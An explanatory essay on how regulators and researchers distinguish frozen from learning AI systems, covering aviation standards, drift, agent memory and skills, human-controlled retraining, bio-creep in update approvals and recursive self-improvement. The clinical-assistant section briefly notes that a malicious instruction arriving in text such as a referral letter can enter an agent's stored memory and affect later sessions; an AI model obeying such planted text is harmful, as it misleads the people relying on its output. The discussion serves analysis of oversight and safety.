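Aviation regulators distinguish learned from learning systems more explicitly than most. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) defines learned AI as static in its operating environment, because engineers train it offline and assess that version before anyone uses it. Learning AI keeps changing in operation. *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, a presentation by the agency's chief scientist for AI (Pham, 2024), adds that learned AI produces deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. The roadmap treats the difference between learned and learning AI as critical to safety because it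 determines whether the algorithm stays under the designer's direct control.

Learned AI is already hard to approve by the usual methods. Aircraft engineers normally trace each piece of software to a requirement, and that requirement to one for the whole aircraft, but nobody can do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network. Engineers can still test the finished network rigorously. The FAA's existing regulations require equipment to perform its intended function and keep failures within acceptable limits, and the agency expects them to be adequate for learned AI once new assurance methods exist. New standards for collision-avoidance equipment use risk models that engineers developed through machine learning.

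Learning AI keeps changing in use, so it has no finished version to test. If each of an airline's 100 aircraft updated its own software once a day, the airline would fly 36,500 versions a year. The FAA concludes that engineers cannot qualify every version and would have to assure the learning itself, either within the learning process or through safeguards in the operating environment. They would have to show in advance that no plausible series of flights could teach the system something false, or something true only of one airport. The FAA suggests this may take new regulations, such as ones requiring active monitoring or repeated certification.

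An accident involving a learning system would also be harder to investigate than that of the X-15, which used a fixed rule, because investigators would need the system's exact weights at the moment of the accident.

For these reasons the FAA treats the assurance of learning AI as a research topic and a "lower priority". In 2024 it expected this research to stay at the earliest stage of readiness for more than three years, but it thought agreed methods for safety-critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years. Its timetable includes an industry standard for learned AI but none for learning AI.

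That standard, ARP6983/ED-324, comes from a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE. According to their presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only "non-adaptive" supervised learning, in which a model trains offline on cases with known answers. "Adaptive" here means learning in use, so the scope corresponds to learned systems, and the draft explicitly rules out online learning. It also stops at design assurance level C, the middle of five grades, which applies to equipment whose failure would be "major" but not "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The committee reasons that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, a scheme that does not fit a model that changes every day.

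The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development. A second issue of the standard is to add techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error guided by rewards. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives June 2027 as the target for a study of what adding them would require.

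The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also begun with models that engineers train before use. Its 2024 concept paper asks for "learning assurance", evidence that the maker has found and corrected errors in the training process and that the model works on unseen data. The paper says EASA would at first accept supervised learning only at assurance level C or below, which excludes the two most critical levels. It would accept unsupervised learning, where the training data don't include the correct answers, only at level D.

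In November 2025 EASA moved from guidance to rulemaking with NPA 2025-07, a proposal it presents as its response to the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and reinforcement learning is to follow. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is to apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

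EASA (2026) published a draft third issue of the concept paper in June. The draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all. Neither addition permits learning in flight. A model can learn by trial and error in a simulator and then fly with frozen weights, and a system can act without supervision for years while its software stays the same.

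### The case against a blanket exclusion

Freezing a model prevents bad updates but not drift. The 2018 review describes a model that predicted flu from Google searches. It did very well at first, but began to overestimate flu as people's search habits changed, because nobody had updated it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (Guan and Bates, 2025) describes a study of five models that predicted the risks of heart surgery, using British data from 2012 to 2019. The study found strong evidence that performance declined over time as the data changed and different variables became important.

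*Safe AI for health and beyond* (2023) argues from such cases that developers focus too much on building one model from one static dataset. It proposes a "Learning Machine" that monitors incoming data and updates the model as the data's statistics change, and says this system should stay safe and become more effective over time. That is optimistic, because monitoring inputs would not reveal that radiologists had been accepting false alarms, and an update that suits new patients can still make the model worse for the kinds of patients it used to handle well.

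The FAA addresses drift by letting makers record data in service, train a new version offline and put it through safety assurance before release. The agency admits that the time needed for assurance limits how often this can happen. It also requires makers to plan for the conditions a product will meet over its life, and handles later departures from those conditions through the programme that monitors aircraft in service. A frozen system is therefore at risk between a change in the world and the next approved release. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that the authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage drift after deployment.

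Learning in use would close that gap only if the right answers arrived quickly. In the British example, new mammography software tripled the recall rate. A learning system would have needed confirmed diagnoses to correct itself, and in breast screening those can take months or years. Kelly and colleagues reduced a similar excess in about two weeks by adjusting a threshold. An aircraft camera that mistakes a taxiway for a runway may get no correction unless the pilot or another sensor supplies one. For safety-critical functions like these, the exclusion gives up little benefit at present.

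Learning in use is easier to justify where feedback comes quickly and mistakes do little harm. Aircraft maintenance may be one such case. Engineers already compare some components with a "digital twin", a virtual copy that receives the same inputs, and call for maintenance when the two diverge. The FAA's roadmap says that AI could make this comparison more thorough, particularly if the system is allowed to learn over time. A mechanic can then inspect the part and check whether the warning was right.

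Another option is to limit what a system can do instead of what it can learn. In runtime assurance, a separate monitor checks each output and hands control to a simpler backup if the output crosses a preset limit. The FAA is studying this approach for learned AI. In principle, it could also contain a system that keeps learning, because the monitor and backup would stay fixed while the system's weights changed. The agency asks why the backup isn't the main system if it can guarantee safe performance. One possible reason is that the backup may be less capable. For example, it might break off a landing that the main system could have completed. Runtime assurance would then protect the aircraft from a bad update, but the airline might discover the problem only through a rising number of abandoned landings.

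## Fixed weights, changing behaviour: context, memory and tools

The FAA describes a model with frozen weights as static. This description works for a network that processes camera images and stores nothing from them. It works less well for large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. With the same weights, a language model can give very different answers depending on the text it has just been given. Software around the model can also store text and feed it back later.

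Many products now use a language model as an agent, which means running it in a loop with tools, such as a search engine, until it finishes a task. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, use "harness" for everything that turns a model into an agent, including its instructions, tools, stored memory and connecting code. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, call this the scaffold, and sort self-improving agents by whether they change the model's weights or the scaffold. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, covers both with one equation:

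(θ(n+1), s(n+1)) = U(θ(n), s(n), e(n))

Here θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the harness has stored, e for new experience and U for the update. If the weights are frozen, θ stays the same but s can keep growing. A maker who says only that the weights are frozen has therefore not said whether s can change.

### The reset boundary

A product can discard temporary changes at several points, called reset boundaries, such as the end of a chat, the deletion of a user's stored notes and a full reinstallation. Anyone claiming that something "persists" therefore has to specify which reset it survives. The table uses the end of a session, when the software clears the conversation, as the reset boundary.

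| Case | What the system stores | Where | What survives the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in a prompt | The examples | The context window, the text a model can read at once | Nothing |
| Revising a draft | The draft and the criticism | The context window | Nothing, though the user keeps the answer |
| Test-time training | Adjusted weights | Usually a temporary copy of the model | Nothing, unless the software saves the copy |
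| Stored memory | Notes on past work | A database outside the model | The notes |
| Skills and software | Procedures, scripts, instructions | Files in the harness | The files |

To test whether a system has changed, a tester can give it a set of tasks in a fresh session, let it work on other cases for some weeks, then clear the session and give it the same tasks again. Nothing in those weeks must give away the answers. The tester should also run each task several times, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness.

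Running the test a third time, without the stored notes, helps show what caused the change. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks at the start, 72 after two months and 61 once the tester removes its notes. Most of the gain then came from the notes. If it had still solved 72 without them, something else must have caused the gain, perhaps a new model from the supplier. Han and colleagues place changes that disappear after such a reset on the lowest of their four levels of evidence.

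### Examples in a prompt

In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. A radiologist might paste in three reports, each with her department's private code for the finding, and ask the model to code a fourth. The model can often continue the pattern even though its training data didn't include the code.

This is learning by Mitchell's definition, because performance improves with experience. But the examples are part of the input, just as a scan is part of the input to the head-scan software. If the radiologist closes the chat and starts a new one, she has to paste them in again.

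### Revising a draft

A model can also criticise its own answer and revise it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that doing this without outside help made models less accurate, though many people had expected it to make them more accurate. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and to 89% after two. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

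Earlier studies had reported gains, but their software stopped the model once its answer matched the known correct one, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers in the same way, GPT-3.5's score on the same common-sense questions rose to 89.7%.

Chen and colleagues report that almost every new system in their survey now bases its criticism on something external, such as running the code or looking up a fact. They also gather later findings, including a study of literary translation by nine models, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology and did less for faithfulness to the original. In another experiment they include, *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025), three small models revised their answers ten times. By the sixth and seventh rounds, the models were changing 55% less text than in the first two,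 while accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly. One outside check in the third round led to a 28% rebound in the amount of text changed. Chen and colleagues take this as renewed progress, but it doesn't show that the answers got better.

Newer results are more mixed. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that unaided revision raised the pooled scores of five models on every benchmark. It helped most on a logic puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, where it removed about two thirds of the errors. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models on three benchmarks and found that revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations.

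Zhang gives a formula that helps to reconcile these results. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Suppose revision repairs 35% of wrong answers (r) and spoils 5% of right ones (h). A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 15 points, but one that starts at 95% loses 3, because it has few errors to repair and many right answers to spoil. The break-even accuracy is r/(r + h), or 87.5%. GPT-4 started well above that on the mathematics problems, though its own repair and spoiling rates may have been different. Revision spoils few right answers on puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, and in Stav and colleagues' logic puzzle it spoiled at most 2.1% of all answers.

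Correcting a mistake in one chat does not change the system, so the model can make the same mistake in the next.

### Test-time training

Test-time training does change the weights during use, by training the model on the input itself. Given a scan from an unfamiliar scanner, for example, the software could hide patches of the image, briefly train the model to fill them in, and then look for bleeds with the adjusted weights. This training doesn't require a radiologist's diagnosis, because the original scan shows what belongs in the hidden patches.

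If the software then restores the original weights, it starts from the same model for every scan, so a tester can treat the whole procedure as a fixed function of the scan. A classification based only on whether the weights change would group this product with version D, which never restores its original weights.

Chen and colleagues describe these updates as lasting for a session, but some versions last longer and belong with learning systems. One turns the model's reasoning, which most systems throw away, into small permanent memories. Another adds a periodic "sleep" phase that moves recent experience into the long-term weights.

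### Notes that outlast the session

Stored memory is the reverse case, in which the system changes while its weights stay the same. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured the effect of stored memory in a simulated bank. An agent handled 97 customer requests four times each, always in a new conversation, and could search about 700 policy documents.

In the baseline condition, the agent kept nothing between conversations. In a second condition, it found out afterwards whether it had succeeded, and in a third it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. In the second and third conditions, it then wrote a short rule ("when this happens, do that") that it could look up later.

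| Model | No memory | Success or failure only | Corrections as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

The figures are success rates over all four attempts. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 requests on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth, while its score stayed roughly level without memory. Only the rules carried over between conversations, so they must account for most of that rise. The rules Claude wrote also worked in a different model, Mistral Large, which reached 28.9% with them.

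However, the rules evidently helped mainly when a request was repeated and did little for new ones. The agent handled all 97 requests once before repeating any, so late in the first round it already had rules from dozens of other requests, yet its first-round scores were close to those without memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each request depends on its own rule. They argue that the agent did not merely store answers, because the simulated customer behaved differently each time. Mistral also lost or misapplied some of what it had gained, and with corrections it repeated a success on the next attempt only 65% of the time. Each condition ran only once, the corrections were always right, and the researchers' employer makes the memory software.

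Another benchmark, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), tests whether experience carries over to different problems. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables have obscure names that change halfway through. The benchmark subtracts each system's score when it starts every question afresh from its score with experience, then divides the result by the largest gain possible. A system that scores 40 out of 100 afresh and 55 with experience has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

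The best system gained 25.4%. It kept the whole history in its context window without any dedicated memory tool, and none of the systems that used such tools did better. Some systems did not revise their early conclusions after feedback that their answers were wrong. Clearing the session would erase the history the best system relied on, so a high gain on this benchmark doesn't mean that a system would pass the reset test.

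### Scripts and skills

Agents that can write files may accumulate software without anyone planning it. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 40 tasks in one continuous session and compared the results with the same tasks in fresh sessions. On the tasks that imitated a smartphone, the agents wrote small programs and reused them without being asked. One program fetched the user's contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, and in later tasks the agents assumed there were no more.

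Runs that used programs with such fixed limits succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs that used programs that checked whether they had fetched everything. The researchers did not assign the programs at random, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

Overall, DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 points lower in continuous sessions, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two points of their usual scores. But the agents became less reliable even when their average scores held steady. In eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, there were fewer tasks that they solved on every repeat, a drop that separate tests in fresh sessions would not have shown.

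Some harnesses keep a library of skills that agents load when needed. A skill is usually a written procedure with code attached. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which skills written by people raised success rates by 16.2 points, while skills written by language models brought no measurable gain. They also warn that a bad skill in a shared library can reach many agents, whereas a bad answer lasts only for its session. Some agents go further and rewrite the code that runs them, which raises the question of whether they are self-improving.

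### A clinical assistant that keeps notes

Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that suggests treatments. Its weights never change, but it writes to two files without human approval. One file holds notes on each patient, for instance that a man's cough began after he started a new blood-pressure drug. The other holds notes on the assistant's own errors, such as "I suggested a full dose for a patient with weak kidneys. Check kidney function first."

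The maker could argue that this is a fixed product, because the same model runs every day and the notes are input, like any medical record. Nobody thinks a records system has learned something when a nurse types into it. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) compares stored notes to a diary, which helps only when its owner consults it. If the hospital deleted the notes, the assistant would perform no better than on its first day.

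Xu and colleagues add a mathematical argument about new combinations. Suppose the assistant has to judge how any two of 20 drugs interact, which makes 190 pairs. It answers correctly for pairs in its notes and gets 60% of the others right. To reach 90% overall, the share p of pairs in the notes must satisfy

p + (1 − p) × 0.6 ≥ 0.9

so p must be at least 75%, or 143 pairs. With 100 drugs it would need 3,713. If the interactions follow a simple rule, a model that trains its weights on examples could learn the rule from far fewer. The argument fails if the frozen model can work out the rule from its notes, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

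The hospital, however, bought the whole assistant, not just a set of weights. After the kidney note, the assistant may suggest a different dose for the next, unrelated patient with weak kidneys. Ending the session doesn't undo this. Xu and colleagues accept that a system with memory may improve substantially; they claim only that the model inside it has not. A doctor who checked a diary before every prescription would also prescribe differently, regardless of what she had memorised. The assistant also wouldn't be "locked" in the FDA's sense, because the same question could get a different answer.

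The two views lead to different tests. If the assistant is a fixed product, the maker can test it once, using cases with realistic patient notes, including some that are wrong or contradict each other. If it is a learning system, a test in January is weak evidence of how the assistant will behave in June. The hospital would have to rerun a fixed set of cases with the current notes, including kinds of patients the assistant used to handle well, because a rule about kidneys might lead it to give other patients too little of a drug. It would also need dated copies of the notes for accident investigators. The hospital should also test what the assistant will write down, because Xu and colleagues warn that when outside text can enter the memory automatically, a malicious instruction can affect later sessions. In a hospital, such an instruction might arrive in a referral letter.

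The fixed-product argument is convincing for the patient notes if the assistant uses them only for the patient they describe, but it fails for the error notes. The hospital can check this by testing the assistant on new patients who appear in neither file, once with the error file empty and once with six months of entries. If the suggestions differ by more than the usual random variation, the assistant has changed how it handles patients in general. That makes it a learning system under the definitions used here, even if the new suggestions are worse. The patient notes would have the same effect if the assistant searched them for similar cases, because the note about one man's cough could then influence another man's treatment.

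Notes are at least easier to control than weights. A pharmacist can read the kidney rule and delete it, but nobody could find the same lesson among millions of altered weights. A sensible-looking note can still mislead, as the contacts program did, so reading the notes is not enough. The hospital could hold new error notes in a queue until staff had tested them as a batch and approved them. The assistant's general rules would then stay fixed between batches.

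## Retraining under human control

When a hospital tests and approves its assistant's notes in batches, people are updating the system again, so it is no longer a learning system. People also update Version C of the head-scan software, but its maker changes weights instead of notes when retraining it each quarter.

Some writers call such products "locked" even though their makers can keep retraining them. *Current status and future trends of clinical diagnoses via image-based deep learning* uses the word this way for two early FDA-approved products, IDx-DR for diabetic eye disease and Viz.AI for stroke.

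### One retraining cycle

Suppose version C runs in 40 hospitals, and in March several of them install a new scanner. The software starts to flag more scans there, and radiologists complain about false alarms. Someone has to decide that the software needs retraining, but that may be nobody's job. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) notes that no rule defines when makers should update such products or who should notice that they have become unreliable. Once someone does notice, the hospital has to stop using the product until an update arrives. Re-approval is slow and expensive, so small companies may put it off.

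The maker collects 6,000 recent scans, including 900 from the new scanner. Radiologists label them without seeing the software's scores, since otherwise the labels could repeat some of its false alarms. Engineers then train a candidate version on a mix of new and old scans, so that it doesn't lose accuracy on scans from the old scanners.

A model retrained on scans from new hospitals should also be tested again on scans from the original hospital, where its performance may have dropped. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, 2024) examined models that detect a collapsed lung. At new hospitals, their area under the ROC curve (AUC) fell by as much as 0.18. Retraining on local scans recovered up to 0.23, but performance at the original hospital then dropped significantly.

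The testers run the candidate and the current version on the same held-out scans. If 200 of these show a bleed, the current version might find 180 and the candidate 186. The candidate finds six more overall, but it may have found 14 that the current version missed and missed 8 that the current version found. Those eight matter because radiologists may have come to rely on the software for bleeds of that kind. Scans on which the versions disagree are also especially worth labelling, since those on which they agree don't affect the difference in accuracy. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, cites a method that requests labels only where the versions differ.

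If staff approve the candidate, they can release it in stages to limit how many patients a bad version can affect before anyone notices. It might run silently in three hospitals for two weeks, then go live there, and reach the other 37 a month later. Staff keep monitoring alarm rates and confirmed diagnoses for each type of scanner. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) proposes that the maker also reassess, after every round of validation and fine-tuning, whether the device may legally stay in use.

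Staff also keep the old version ready in case they need to restore it. This is an imperfect remedy because the old version still has the fault that prompted the retraining, and restoring it does not correct diagnoses that radiologists have already made. Luo and colleagues similarly note that rolling back a robot's software does not repair a damaged object.

### Five points of control

A person can hold control at five points in this cycle.

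| Point | What a person decides | What may happen without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Whether to retrain | Training starts on a fixed date or when alarms rise |
| Data | Which cases and labels to use | The software trains on whatever the hospital recorded |
| Test | What the candidate must achieve, and on which cases | The software applies a preset test, or none |
| Release | Whether this version reaches users | Every candidate goes out, or every one that passes |
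| Reversal | Whether to restore the old version | The software restores it when a measurement falls, or nobody can |

The label "retraining under human control" is accurate only if people actually control which versions are released. Without that control, version C is just version D with less frequent updates. A person's signature counts as control only if that person has the authority to refuse, time to consider, and results from a test that the new version could have failed. If staff have approved 60 versions in a row within minutes of receiving each one, their approval is probably a formality.

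The other points allow more automation. Retraining can start on a schedule without weakening human control, since staff can still reject the result. Automatic data collection is riskier. If the same faulty labels are in both the training and test scans, the candidate will score well for repeating the errors, so someone has to check the test labels independently. Being able to reverse an update limits the damage but can't replace control over release, because patients will already have been exposed to the new version.

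### How approved updates can add up to a loss

A product can get worse over a series of updates even when staff review each one carefully. Testers can rarely prove that a new version is exactly as good as the old one, so they may accept it if it is worse by no more than a set margin. With a margin of 2 percentage points, a product that starts with a sensitivity of 90% could fall to 80% over five approvals that all follow the rules, and it would then miss twice as many bleeds as the first version. Comparing each candidate with the original version prevents this, because any candidate below 88% would be rejected.

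Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep", since it can also happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic software. In the simulations, a maker keeps proposing new versions, and an automatic policy approves or rejects each one using newly collected data. A version is acceptable if neither its sensitivity nor its specificity is more than 5 points below the reference version's and at least one of them is higher.

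Under this rule, two updates can leave a product worse on both measures, even though each is acceptable compared with the version before it. In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures switching places each time. A product that began at 80% on both would move to 77.5% and 81.25%, and then to 78.75% on both.

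In the second, more realistic simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternately worsened and improved in ten-round stretches. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end, averaged over 50 runs of each simulation. Specificity was nearly the same.

| Policy | Reference for each new version | Proposals that steadily worsen | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
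| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | None, every update passes | Not reported | 71.1% |
| Reset | The version now in use | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Reset approved about nine updates in the first simulation and lost 7 points. Baseline prevented most of that loss but did poorly in the second simulation, where the original version was so weak that bad proposals still compared well with it. Baseline approved about 42 updates there and lost some of the product's earlier gains, because comparing only with the original protects the starting level but not later improvements.

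The BAC policy handled both cases by comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. A test at the usual 5% level can let a bad candidate through about one time in twenty, so a maker who keeps proposing versions will eventually get one approved by chance. BAC therefore sets an error budget of at most 0.2 expected bad approvals in a window of 15 rounds. Each new set of tests uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again when those tests leave the window.

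This caution delays good updates. In a simulation where the maker retrained the same model on a growing dataset, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, but average sensitivity over the whole period was 92.2% under the Blind policy and 82.5% under the BAC policy.

BAC's guarantee also fails if the ranking of versions keeps changing. In one simulation, a candidate could look better in some rounds although it was worse on average. BAC's average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. This limitation matters because drift is one of the main reasons to retrain.

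*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses that problem with a policy that learns from monitoring data how readily to approve updates. The software may also abstain, for example by leaving a scan to the radiologist. If abstaining counts as a loss of 0.10 and the permitted margin is 0.02, the policy keeps the expected average loss at or below 0.12, however bad the proposed updates are. In tests, it abstained more when performance often dropped and approved good updates quickly when conditions were stable. The guarantee holds only if correct diagnoses are available for a sample of patients in every round and the patient population changes no faster than a known limit.

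Another approach is to require a gain instead of tolerating a small loss. Sunaryono tested the rule of accepting any update that raises the validation score. Across five collections of prediction tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates showed no improvement or did worse on data reserved from the start, partly because developers had picked the best of several candidates. Where the apparent gain was half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. Sunaryono's alternative accepts an update only if a cautious estimate of its gain exceeds a fixed margin, which cut the share of false improvements to at most 1.7%. Such a rule makes bio-creep unlikely on the measure it tests, though other measures could still decline.

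### Driving software

Carmakers apply the retraining cycle to a product with millions of copies. Tesla's public descriptions of its Autopilot software suggest that the company trains it centrally, though drivers may assume that their own car learns from their journeys. In 2017 Tesla asked owners to share short clips from the cars' outside cameras so that its software could learn to recognise lane lines, street signs and traffic lights. The company later stated on its AI web page that a full build of Autopilot involved 48 networks and took 70,000 hours of training on graphics processors. That would take a single processor eight years, so a parked car could not do it overnight.

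According to this account, two cars with the same hardware and software version run the same networks, even if they have been driven on very different journeys. Each car may still store minor settings of its own, such as the driver's seat position.

In Europe, Japan and other places that apply the United Nations' vehicle rules, UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates. It defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including changes to configuration parameters, which would cover new network weights. The vehicle maker needs a certified system for managing updates, and the certificate lasts at most three years. For each update, the maker must assess and record whether the change affects any system that the authorities have approved. If the change affects the approval, the maker must go back to the approval authority; otherwise it can release the update without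 further approval. The United States has no comparable approval step. Makers certify their own vehicles, and the safety regulator can order a recall afterwards.

The UN regulation also requires that a car can return to its previous software, or reach a safe state, if an update fails or stops partway. This requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive worse. Reversing that kind of update depends on the maker's monitoring.

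Driving software that follows this process counts as retrained under human control, because the maker's staff can stop any version before it reaches the road. For some updates, an authority can also do this.

### Robot fleets

Robots that learn from their own work also send experience to a central computer, but some get updates far more often. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used a method called RECAP to train robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The robots attempt a task, people label each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. The researchers then retrain the model on all the data collected so far and use the new version for the next round. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour, and a single round often improved performance significantly.

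Each RECAP round starts from the same pre-trained model instead of the previous round's version, which the researchers found useful for avoiding drift over several rounds. Errors in one version's weights therefore don't pass directly to the next, although the data that version collected do. Between rounds, people can test the new version and refuse it. RECAP is retraining under human control if people use that chance to decide whether to accept each version.

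In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), sixteen two-armed robots shared one model for eight tasks, including restocking shelves and brewing tea. A central computer trained the model on the robots' experience and sent the latest version to the fleet every 50 training steps. The median delay between publishing a version and a robot receiving it was 38 seconds, less than the three to five minutes that a single attempt at making tea takes. The published algorithm includes no test or approval before release. Within a four-hour training budget, the average score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 out of 1.

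People stepped in throughout when a robot needed correcting. This gave them some control over the data and over the robot they were correcting, but not over which version the fleet ran next. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety. During such a run the fleet is a learning system, even though no robot trains itself. The fleet differs from the cars in how versions are released, not in where the training happens.

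*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used a similar loop with up to 96 robots. After initial training by experts, operators only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. The software compared failures with similar moments in successful attempts, then trained more heavily on the successful actions. On robots that had supplied no training data, the success rate for packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The robots can run different versions at the same time, so the system records which version produced each action.

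Testing every update properly would slow these loops down. *Learning from Fleet Experience* used 120 trials per task to evaluate each model. At four minutes a trial, testing one task this way would occupy all 16 of Wang and colleagues' robots for half an hour. Even then, a model with a true success rate of 95% could easily score between 91% and 99%, so the test might well miss a drop of 2 percentage points.

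### Automatic release after a test

A maker could let software release every candidate that passes a preset test, without anyone looking at the result. People would arguably still be in control, because they wrote the test, chose the margin and can switch the process off. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper proposed something similar for medical software. The agency would approve a maker's plan for future changes, and the maker could then follow it without further intervention. Today's predetermined change control plans still use this idea. A good automatic test may also be stricter than a committee that approves everything. The argument that people remain in control depends on the test covering what matters, on conditions staying roughly as the test's writers expected, and on someone watching who can stop the releases.

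The opposing answer is that nobody decided to release this version. A reviewer might notice that all eight newly missed bleeds were in children, which a test of overall sensitivity would not reveal. In Han and colleagues' terms, the automatic test would be part of the improver. How much this objection matters in practice depends on whether a reviewer would actually examine the results and know enough to spot what the test had missed.

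Under the definitions used here, the opposing answer is correct. People control the rule but not the release, so the product is a learning system with a gate. This classification doesn't mean it is less safe than version C, since a well-designed gate may do better than a careless reviewer.

Feng and colleagues suggest a compromise, because none of their policies could control errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. Human experts would fully review the product every couple of years, and an automatic policy would approve updates in between. If each automatic release had to stay within 2 points of the last human-reviewed version, the product could lose no more than 2 points between reviews, apart from testing errors. The experts would also have to compare the current version with the best earlier ones, or bio-creep could continue at 2 points per review.

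## Self-improving systems and recursive self-improvement

An automatic gate that tolerates small losses does not make a product self-improving. The maker of the head-scan software could tighten the gate to release a retrained version only if that version finds more bleeds on held-out scans without raising more false alarms. If the scores then kept rising, the product would be self-improving in the sense used here, because no person chooses which versions to keep. But its improver, the program that collects the scans, trains a candidate and tests it, would be the same in round 50 as in round 1.

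### Changing, improving, and improving at improving

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes three levels. The lowest is self-modification, in which a program changes its own code without making it work better. For example, some computer viruses scramble their code each time they copy themselves so that security software won't recognise them, but what they do stays the same.

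In weak self-improvement, the software gets better at its task but its basic method stays the same. For example, a genetic algorithm generates many variants of a program's settings, scores them, and breeds new variants from the best. Yampolskiy expects these gains to shrink once the software has made the easy improvements. In strong, or recursive, self-improvement, the software also gets better at improving itself.

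A program can improve its own code and still not get much better. Yampolskiy's example is a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. When it processes itself, it might become 20% faster on the first pass and 3% faster on the second, then stop gaining after a few more. It would run faster, but it could only make the same kinds of savings as before, and none would be left in its own code. Yampolskiy therefore counts software as recursively self-improving only if it could replace its whole approach with a different one, several times over. He also excludes systems that merely get more memory or faster processors. To qualify, a system would have to design a faster kind of memory, since buying more of the old kind doesn't make it better at improving itself.

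### Where the definitions disagree

Self-improvement was already on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reports that attempts to build a system that could improve itself indefinitely failed for the next half century, and that critics called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Yampolskiy sketches one argument for their view, which is that a program able to build a more capable program must already have had that capability. In a sense this is true, because the original program could solve the harder problem by building the better program first. But the new program may need only a minute where the old one would have needed a year, and that would count as an improvement on a test with a time limit.

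The early program EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules as code that it could edit and test, so it could change its own improver. But Ren and colleagues note that in practice its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and weeded out unproductive rules.

The best-known account of recursive self-improvement comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion". This account doesn't require a machine to edit itself. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Good's passage alongside later definitions.

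Good's argument depends on how quickly the ability to design machines grows with intelligence. The favourable assumption, which the philosopher David Chalmers later named the "proportionality thesis", is that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more capable than the one that designed it, the twentieth successor is 6.7 times as capable as the original. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every successor remains less than 1.22 times as capable as the original.

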